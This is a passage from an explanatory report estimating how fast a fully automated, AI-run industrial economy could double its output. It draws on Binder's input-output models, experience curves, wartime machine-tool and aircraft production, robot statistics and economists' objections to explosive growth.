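Davidson and Hadshar expect far more, a two- to fourfold gain from putting AI in charge of the machines. One case gives some support to the lower end of their range. *Small Steps for Workers, a Giant Leap for Productivity* (Hendel and Spiegel, 2014) studies a steel mini mill that doubled its output over 12 years while running around the clock and making the same product with almost the same equipment. The mill had less downtime, ran more batches in the same time and got more steel from each batch. Investment and an incentive plan explain part of the increase, and Hendel and Spiegel think most of the rest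 came from gradual experimentation.

Because the equipment barely changed, this was a gain in output per unit of capital, which determines growth. But it was only one mill, and AI would have to make improvements in months that took these workers 12 years. Some of the gain also overlaps with the gain from higher utilisation, since a mill with less downtime is closer to running 168 hours a week.

### Equipment that wears out sooner

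Suppose a factory can buy a solid shed that costs $100 and lasts 30 years, or a flimsy one that costs $60 and lasts 10 years. The annual cost of each is the interest on its price plus wear. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the solid shed costs $8.33 a year and the flimsy one costs $9. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the interest rate is 80 per cent, and the solid shed costs $83 a year while the flimsy one costs $54. The flimsy shed is cheaper at any interest rate above about 7 per cent.

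Durability is worth little in a fast-growing economy. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in 30 years, so machines built today would be a negligible share of the capital stock for most of their lives.

To estimate how much cheaper equipment could become, Binder assumes that firms have already chosen the best designs for an interest rate of 5 per cent. From this he can infer how much faster a slightly cheaper design would wear out, but not how far engineers could cut costs. Without a limit on these savings, his model produces implausibly flimsy equipment, because a foundation has to carry its load and a cable its current even if the owner plans to replace them next year.

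He therefore limits how much each type of asset can shrink. The AI model Claude estimated these limits by judging how much each asset's main components could shrink, and no measurements support them. With these limits and no other changes, the growth rate rises from 0.68 to just under 0.85 a year. About half the gain comes from buildings other than housing. Broadcasting equipment and computers could shrink most, by factors of 1.6 and 1.5, but each adds less than 0.005 to the growth rate because they are a small part of the capital stock.

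Binder also tries a milder case with a 10 per cent reduction for every asset, which he considers conservative. He isn't sure that engineers could reach the limits that Claude suggested.

### More robots and fewer machines

Firms today buy machines partly to avoid paying wages. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage, so using more robots and less specialised equipment would often be cheaper. For example, a factory might replace an automatic packing line with robots that pack boxes by hand.

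How much firms would replace equipment with labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, every plant needs labour and equipment in fixed proportions, so cheaper labour doesn't change the mix. At an elasticity of one, a tenfold fall in the price of labour relative to equipment leads firms to use ten times as much labour per unit of equipment. At one-half, they use about three times as much. Estimates for manufacturing plants lie between zero and one. With Binder's central value, half of all industries cut their specialised equipment per unit of output by more than half, and half of all industries more than double their robots and computers.

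He warns against taking these results too seriously. Economists estimated the elasticity from small changes in wages, but he applies it to a fall of more than 90 per cent. The elasticity probably also varies between industries. Robots can do more of the work in assembly or construction, but adding robots can't replace the smelting pots needed to make aluminium.

### All four changes together

With all four changes combined, the economy would grow at a rate of 1.28 a year under Binder's central assumption about cheaper equipment, doubling in about six and a half months. With Claude's limits, the rate would be 1.41 and the economy would double in about six months. Two-thirds of the increase from 0.68 to 1.28 comes from the three changes Binder is less sure of.

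Construction delays reduce the growth gained from more productive equipment, and they reduce it more when the economy is growing faster. In the earlier growth rule for a single sector with a delay of *L* years, making equipment 1 per cent more productive raises the growth rate *g* by 1 / (1 + *gL*) per cent. With an average delay of three months, that is 0.85 per cent when the economy grows at 0.68 a year and 0.76 per cent when it grows at 1.28 a year.

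### Why older factories could copy themselves faster

To see whether older production methods were faster, Binder also applied the same calculation, with free labour, to US input-output tables going back to 1947. He found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. It falls by a similar proportion when he removes offices and other things for people from each year's table. With plants running as they do now, the 2017 rate is 0.61 a year, which would put the 1947 rate above 1.2, a doubling in less than seven months.

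Output per worker rose enormously over the same period, but firms achieved this mostly by giving each worker more machinery, which made sense when labour was expensive. Binder's example is a steel mill that employs fifty workers in 1947 and five in 2017. The older mill needs less capital per tonne of steel, so it would be the better one to copy if robots did the work. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he cites this finding to support his guess about China's growth.

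The 1947 figure depends on rough data. Binder estimated the makeup of that year's capital by scaling the 1963 breakdown by type to the 1947 totals. He also assumes that factories in every year had as much spare capacity as in 2017. American firms built few civilian factories during the Depression and the Second World War, so they may have been running their plants unusually hard in 1947. If so, Binder's estimate would understate how much equipment the older methods needed, and his allowance for emergency running would overstate how much more those plants could produce.

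### Choosing the cheapest recipe from five years

A modern economy couldn't return entirely to the methods of 1947, because nobody then knew how to make robots or computer chips. Binder therefore imagines five islands, each using the methods of a different year (1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017). Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it supplies to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to provide its own construction and business services. Binder then uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mix under constraints, to find which islands should make each good for the whole economy to grow fastest.

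Of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables, he finds 97 whose products he can compare with those of at least some earlier years. He sorts them by how reliable the comparison is:

- goods that he can measure in physical units such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours;
- goods that he also measures in physical units, although the products have changed somewhat;
- goods that he compares by value after adjusting for inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017.

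In the solution, methods from the oldest tables produce most of the heavy industrial goods, and methods from the 1987 table produce most of the machinery. The 1972 methods produce little. The growth rate is 1.12 a year with only the most reliable group of goods and without offices and other things for people. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 goods, better management and cheaper equipment. Binder doesn't add the switch from machines to robots here, because the older methods already use more labour.

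The next table compares these results with the earlier ones. All assume emergency running, the central estimate of the cost of robots and computing, and shortened delays.

| Methods | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Evidence for the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plants in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months | In use today |
| The same, without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months | In use today |
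| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months | Existing techniques, but Binder estimates the savings |
| Cheapest of five years, most reliable goods, without offices and other things for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months | In use today or in the past |
| Cheapest of five years, all 97 goods, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months | Past methods, with looser comparisons and estimated savings |

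The last row is uncertain because goods with the same name can be very different products, and inflation adjustments capture changes in quality poorly. Statisticians have also changed their categories. The 2017 tables group precious-metal mining with iron mining, while older ones group it with copper mining, so Binder had to exclude it.

Data errors probably also account for some of the apparent gain, because the calculation chooses among up to five recipes for each of 97 goods. If an error in the 1963 data makes a product appear to need less equipment than it really did, the calculation is more likely to choose the 1963 recipe for it.

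The result also depends on the assumptions about timber. Binder assumes that the economy cuts existing forests, which takes 90 days from harvest to finished wood. Allowing a year for trees to grow changes the growth rates for the combined recipes by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. Real trees take decades, so an economy that doubled several times would run out of mature forest unless it used less wood.

The assumption that the 1972 island must use 1972 methods for everything, from making aluminium to construction and legal work, could instead make the estimated time too long. Real engineers could combine an old smelter design with modern construction, which might be faster than using entirely old or entirely modern methods.

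Energy could be a more serious limit than any of these. The rates in the table assume today's mix of fuels, and Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. In an all-electric economy, current solar farms would cap growth at 0.64 a year. Lighter equipment in other industries could raise that cap only by making solar farms easier to build. Doubling every four to eight months without fossil fuels would therefore probably require a power system closer to Binder's thin-film design. Binder also hasn't recalculated the effect of poorer ores for the new mix of methods.

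### Learning by doing

Binder's estimates in Part 3 use known techniques, but techniques would probably improve as production grew. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double for a product's cost to halve, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

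| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide the raw data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy are based on doublings of research spending instead of production. To use them, Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots would double each time the number of robots did.

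They conclude that the stock of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of the stock, and the first doubling time was one year, the stock would double nine times in less than four years, instead of the nine years needed at a constant growth rate. Growth would keep accelerating, so in this model even an unlimited number of doublings would take no more than 4.3 years. That is physically impossible, so the model must fail at some point.

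Davidson and Hadshar estimate how short the doubling time could become by calculating how many robots the Earth could support. If 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so production could grow about a billionfold, or 30 doublings. After those 30 doublings, the doubling time would be a few days if costs halved every five doublings, a few hours if they halved every three, and less than a second if they halved every doubling.

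Steelworks, cement kilns and buildings are already common, so their production cannot double 30 more times. The world uses about 18 trillion watts of power, and 5 per cent of the sunlight is about 560 times that, which leaves room for about nine doublings. Starting from the number of humanoids makes the scope for learning look much larger. The next table compares the two starting points, assuming an initial doubling time of one year and no construction delays.

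| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings | Doubling time after 9 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than a second | 17 hours |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 6 days | 3.4 months |

Nine doublings is the better guide for industry as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation omits factories, machines and infrastructure, and that any of these could slow growth if its costs fell more slowly.

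Delays in putting new equipment to work would also prevent the shortest doubling times. A plant that produced 1,000 times its own value each year would double every six hours if new equipment started work at once. With a one-month delay, it would double every six and a half days.

Lower costs also don't always mean faster copying. Much of the past fall in costs came from saving labour, and Binder's historical tables show that this made industry slower at reproducing its own capital. If costs in the future economy fell in the same way, its maximum growth rate could stay the same or even fall. Engineers would have good reason to save equipment instead, but the historical experience curves don't show how quickly they would succeed.

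### What living things show

Davidson and Hadshar also use biology to estimate the fastest possible doubling time. They base the estimate on animals with brains, which can respond to what they sense, and exclude bacteria as too simple to build complex machines. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about once a day. Rats are stronger and more capable, but take longer to double. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest.

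One reader objected that there is no reason to think evolution produced the fastest possible doubling time. Cars are faster than cheetahs, and engineers might also design machines that reproduce faster than flies.

Biology doesn't show that machines could match flies either. A fruit fly grows from food that other organisms have made, while an industrial base has to start with ore and rock. Plants and algae start with minerals, air and sunlight, but Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar note that no one knows how to program a fly's brain, so even a billion flies could not follow instructions to build a factory.

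Another reader suggested using biology, though nobody has done anything like this. Engineers could produce large amounts of fast-growing, insect-like tissue, reshape it into larger animals the way a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and have the animals build factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest stage of growth to come from nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Smaller machines process their own mass in material faster, but they still need energy. Binder argues that even nanotechnology would take weeks to double its energy supply if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because its batteries and cables would face the same physical limits. He can't rule out doubling the energy supply in several days if the machines could do all their work beside their solar panels.

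## How fast machine-building industries have expanded, and what holds real growth below the maximum

American machine-tool makers doubled their output about once a year for three years during the Second World War, one of the fastest expansions on record. This is close to the maximum growth rate that Binder calculates for an automated economy, but the machine-tool makers had outside help that a self-copying industrial base would not have. Most industries whose growth was not driven by war took two years or longer to double their output.

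### American machine tools, 1939 to 1942

Arms factories need lathes, mills and grinders before they can make anything, so the machine-tool industry expanded first. TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* put its deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gave slightly different figures from the builders' trade association: $450 million in 1940, $775 million in 1941 and an expected $1.5 billion in 1942. If the industry met that forecast, its output rose 7.5 times from 1939 to 1942, doubling about every 12 months.

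It seems to have come close. In December 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the US war economy, said that makers had over $1 billion of unfilled orders, or nine months' work, according to *Machine Tools* (1942), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Times-Age. That implies output of at least $1.3 billion a year. The Board also said that production was fifteen times the 1939 level. If 1939 output was $200 million, that would be $3 billion a year, so the Board must have used a different baseline or counted something else.

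Labour grew more slowly than output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Monthly Labor Review* (1943) estimates that the industry had 30,800 wage earners in January 1939 and 122,600 four years later, while the average week rose from 38 hours to a peak of 55. Total hours worked rose 5.5-fold between January 1939 and December 1942, doubling every 19 months. Hours for the whole of 1942 were 3.8 times those for 1939, while the value of output was about 7.5 times as high. Part of the gap arises because machine-tool makers subcontracted everything from small parts to complete machines, and the Bureau didn't count the subcontractors' workers. Higher prices and faster work probably explain some of the rest.

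Output doubled far more often than capacity did. The Bureau followed 61 established firms, whose share of the industry's wage earners rose from 64 per cent in October 1939 to 67 per cent in April 1943, so new firms took no share from them. According to the Bureau, using existing plants harder is the quickest way to raise production, because new plants are slow and expensive to build. A plant that ran one 38-hour shift a week in 1939 could run about four times as long before it needed more machines.

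That reserve can be used only once, and a shortage of workers limited its use. TIME's *Kokomo's Count* reported that the lack of skilled labour became serious when machine-tool makers tried to add third and fourth shifts, and that some supervisors had to work 70 hours a week. The Bureau described the industry as unmechanised, even though it made mass production possible in other industries.

According to the trade magazine American Machinist, US machine-tool output peaked in 1942, and the country made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous forty years. By September 1943 many of the plants were switching to munitions, because the armed forces had nearly all the tools they needed. Makers had also lost most of their business a decade earlier, when the index in FRED's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States* fell from 285 in 1929 to 38 in 1932, a drop of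 87 per cent. That history gives them good reason to be slow to build new factories in a boom.

### Aircraft, robots and consumer goods

American aircraft makers grew at a similar speed. According to *The Production Record*, a history of wartime aircraft production, they built about 13,000 planes in 1940, less than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military planes in 1944. Annual military output therefore doubled at least every 12 months or so, and total output about every 17 months. *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (Levenson 1944) reports that employment in the industry rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943.

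For peacetime goods, Davidson and Hadshar say that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. They give no yearly figures and don't specify whether they mean annual sales or the number in use. These can grow at different rates when growth is uneven, as with industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, which counts both, reports in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, more than double the number ten years earlier. But installations had passed 500,000 in 2021 and barely grew over the next three years, while the number of robots at work kept rising because factories added more than they scrapped.

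Robot installations rose by 11 per cent in 2025 to over 600,000, above the 575,000 that IFR had forecast, and the number of robots in use rose by 9 per cent to 5 million (IFR 2026). At 9 per cent a year, the number in use would double in eight years, compared with the six years that Davidson and Hadshar give for the most recent doubling.

China's robot stock has grown faster, with a doubling time of at least 3.6 years. The Federation's president said that it doubled in three years, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024 (China Daily, 2025). But the same article reports that the 295,000 installations in 2024 were a record, so three years of installations could have added at most 885,000 robots. The stock must therefore have been above 1.1 million at the end of 2021.

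| Industry | What grew | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools | Value of output | 1939–42 | 12 months |
| US machine tools | Hours worked | 1939–42 | 19 months |
| US aircraft | Planes built per year | 1940–44 | 12–17 months |
| Solar panels, smartphones, electric cars | Not stated | Not stated | About 2 years |
| Professional service robots, world | Units shipped per year | 2024–25 | 3.2 years |
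| Industrial robots, China | Robots in use | 2021–24 | At least 3.6 years |
| Industrial robots, world | Robots in use | 2024–25 | 8 years |
| Industrial robots, world | Robots installed per year | 2014–24 | Just under 10 years |

None of these industries supported itself. The wartime ones took workers, steel, electricity and buildings from an economy many times their size. A single industry can therefore grow faster than the whole economy's maximum rate for several years, but industries could not all draw on one another this way at once. An automated base could not take two million workers from elsewhere and would have to build robots to do their work.

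An industry can also grow far more slowly than that rate if customers don't want more of its product. FANUC's robots could build their own replacements in days, yet the company used less than three-quarters of its capacity in 2021. The slow growth in robots is therefore weak evidence of how fast factories could make them, and much better evidence of how fast factories buy them at today's prices and with today's software.

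### Starting with too few machine builders

An automated economy would also have to borrow from the old one at first. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder begins with a simple version of this problem. Investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a new sector that needs no workers. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital *K* also grows at the rate *g* by itself. If GDP is *Y* and the old economy stays the same size,

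*dK/dt = gK + sY*

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after *t* years is (*sY/g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1). It matches the old economy when it reaches *kY*, where *k* is the capital-output ratio, and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(1 + *gk/s*) / *g*

Binder puts US investment in physical capital, including housing, at about 13 per cent of GDP and treats this as a rough upper limit on *s*. If *s* is at that limit, GDP is 100, the capital-output ratio is 3 and the growth rate is 0.6 a year, the new sector has capital of 18 after one year, 50 after two, 109 after three, 217 after four and 300 after four and a half. By then investors have put in about 59, so the sector has made four-fifths of its capital itself.

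The next table gives the time in years for other values, again with *k* = 3.

| Share of GDP invested | *g* = 0.45 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

The middle column agrees with Binder's results of about five years with 13 per cent invested and about twelve with 0.1 per cent. Investing 130 times less makes the wait less than three times as long, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. The wait therefore depends more on the growth rate than on the amount invested.

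The formula makes two simplifications that push the result in opposite directions. It finds when the new sector has as much *capital* as the old economy, but the new sector's output would catch up sooner, after about 3.6 years in the worked case. This is because a sector that can grow at 0.6 a year produces at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital, compared with 33 cents in the old economy. The formula also ignores that diverting all investment would make the old economy shrink, since most investment today replaces worn-out equipment.

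The simple version also assumes that investors can turn any dollar of GDP into machines. Today's economy makes too little machinery for that. Binder therefore models 71 sectors separately. Each can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows, and a planner chooses where to put new equipment. Consumption, exports and imports stay at current levels in the model.

Machinery and metals double their output within months in this model, because they start small and the planner puts most of the early investment into them. Construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the size of the economy, because everything else uses energy. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each doubling if new equipment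 starts work at once.

| Assumptions | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With robots and computing, plants running as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With robots and computing, emergency running | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

In every row of the table, the first doubling takes more than twice as long as the third. By the third doubling, the economy is growing at nearly its maximum rate. Running plants around the clock saves almost two years on the first doubling. This gain is available only once, and machine-tool makers used it in the war.

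Delays add to these times. Binder uses a delay of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment, an average of 0.3 to 0.5 years. With these delays, the first doubling with emergency running takes about four years. Wartime production had similar lags. TIME reported that the weapons in use in 1942 came from plants that had opened in 1941, with machine tools ordered in late 1940.

Converting existing buildings and machines hardly speeds up growth. Even recovering an unrealistically large share of their value would save a few months at most. The US has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most are already in use, and houses are of little use for building factories. Converting a few car plants could still multiply a tiny industry such as robot making many times over, but it could not double the electricity supply.

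The model's growth in its early months may be too fast. Wartime American machine-tool makers, with government money and urgent demand, took about a year to double, while the model's machinery sector doubles in months. A shortage of skilled labour limited the wartime makers, and robots would remove that limit. But the model assumes that every machine builder can switch to making whatever the planner wants next, and that the planner knows years in advance what that will be. It also starts with automation already complete, although Binder notes that the economy would probably have shifted towards making capital goods by then, which would shorten the transition.

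### How much people consume

All of the 71-sector results so far hold consumption at today's level, so the share of output invested has to rise steeply. With emergency running, that share passes 60 per cent in the second year and approaches 90 per cent in the fourth. Binder doesn't think a real economy would do this. He tries a range of saving rates, without letting consumption of any good fall below today's level. Economists would usually calculate the best saving rate from how much people value consumption now compared with later, but he doubts that any such model would hold in an economy changing this fast.

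| Share of output saved | Average delay | Years to double electricity and other utilities | Years to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

The second row is the basis for his article's claim that electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two. Saving more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed up the first doubling, because extra money can't make machine builders expand any faster. With no delays, saving 20 per cent, about the present rate, still doubles utilities in under six years.

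Once the economy has the right mix of industries, the single-sector growth rule is enough to show how consumption affects growth. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of capital makes 0.9 units a year and 0.1 units of it wear out each year. The table covers two cases, one where the reinvested share applies to all output and one where it applies only to what remains after replacing worn-out equipment.

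| Share reinvested | Doubling time, share of all output | Doubling time, share after replacing wear |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 2 years | 21 months |
| 30% | 4.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 20% | 8.7 years | 4.3 years |

The 21 months is close to Binder's figure of 20 months. The bottom row shows why reinvestment matters as much as automation. An automated economy that saved as little as the United States does now would double every four to nine years, still several times faster than the world economy has grown since 1900.

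Limiting consumption to half of output would also not make people poor for long. An economy that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold in five years. Half of its output would then be four times the original total, whereas people consume about four-fifths of that total today.

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US GDP over a decade. Binder reasonably objects that the estimate essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years. But it doesn't contradict Binder's own estimate, because Acemoglu calculates the gain from automating a small part of today's work and Binder calculates what happens after automation is complete. They disagree about how much work AI will be able to do.

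The two sides also measure different things, since Binder counts physical output and most economists forecast GDP. If machines made goods ever more cheaply while haircuts and childcare still needed people, a growing share of spending would go to those services, an effect economists call cost disease. If physical output grew at 0.7 a year but goods had fallen to a tenth of all spending, goods would add only about 7 percentage points to GDP growth. Binder accepts that cost disease is real but says it doesn't stop anyone from building factories, so a forecast of modest GDP growth can be compatible with very fast industrial expansion.

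Incomplete automation is a more serious problem. Across the industries that Jones and Tonetti studied, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. They estimate that if firms had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated by 1950, US private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for those tasks contributed little, because the tasks people still did limited production.

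If robots could weld and lift but not connect wiring, adding more robots would soon be worth little. Binder expects freed workers to fill such gaps for the first few doublings, and thinks someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. He adds that only tasks in fields such as construction, machining and assembly affect how fast factories multiply, so it makes no difference whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. The argument depends on how soon AI can do the last few jobs on a building site or in a machine shop. If firms automated those jobs one at a time, as they automated jobs after 1950, industry would grow at the pace of automation and the self-production time of factories would hardly matter.

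The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that models of explosive growth, in which output is proportional to capital raised to a power *α*, keep growth steady only if *α* is exactly 1. If *α* is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows, as it does in the model with a fixed supply of natural resources.

This is correct in the long run, but it is of little use for the first few doublings. The table shows how much longer capital takes to grow 32-fold (five doublings) when *α* is below 1, ignoring wear.

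| *α* | Extra time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 44% |

Even in the last row, an economy that would have taken five years takes a little over seven. Natural resources' share of income today would put *α* at about 0.95.

Slow adoption is the objection with the most evidence. Electric motors, computers and industrial robots all took decades to spread. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, and that a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about whether artificial general intelligence arrives in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like a new kind of machine, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet.

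That comparison is weaker for factories, because a chatbot needs no building, wiring or safety fence. Robot installations hardly grew between 2021 and 2024, when generative AI spread fastest. The formula for the new sector suggests that if hesitant investors put in 1 per cent of GDP a year instead of 13, the sector would need about four more years to match the old economy.

Regulation could also slow growth by adding delays. In Binder's model, lengthening the average delay from six months to a year adds about a year and a half to the first doubling, and permits for power lines and mines could easily cause the extra six months. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain because an automated industry could operate almost anywhere. A US state that banned the robots would lose the industry to its neighbours, and a country that banned them would fall behind its rivals. Even if the United States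 and China agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from acquiring the robots. This argument about incentives is less certain than the production figures. Governments could control a few critical supplies, such as advanced chips, more easily than they could police every factory.

Finally, people might not want that many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than three doublings. He expects cheap production to create new wants, such as custom-built mansions, and armed forces could absorb much more. But machine builders would expand only if they believed orders would continue. American toolmakers grew for four years before most of their customers had enough.
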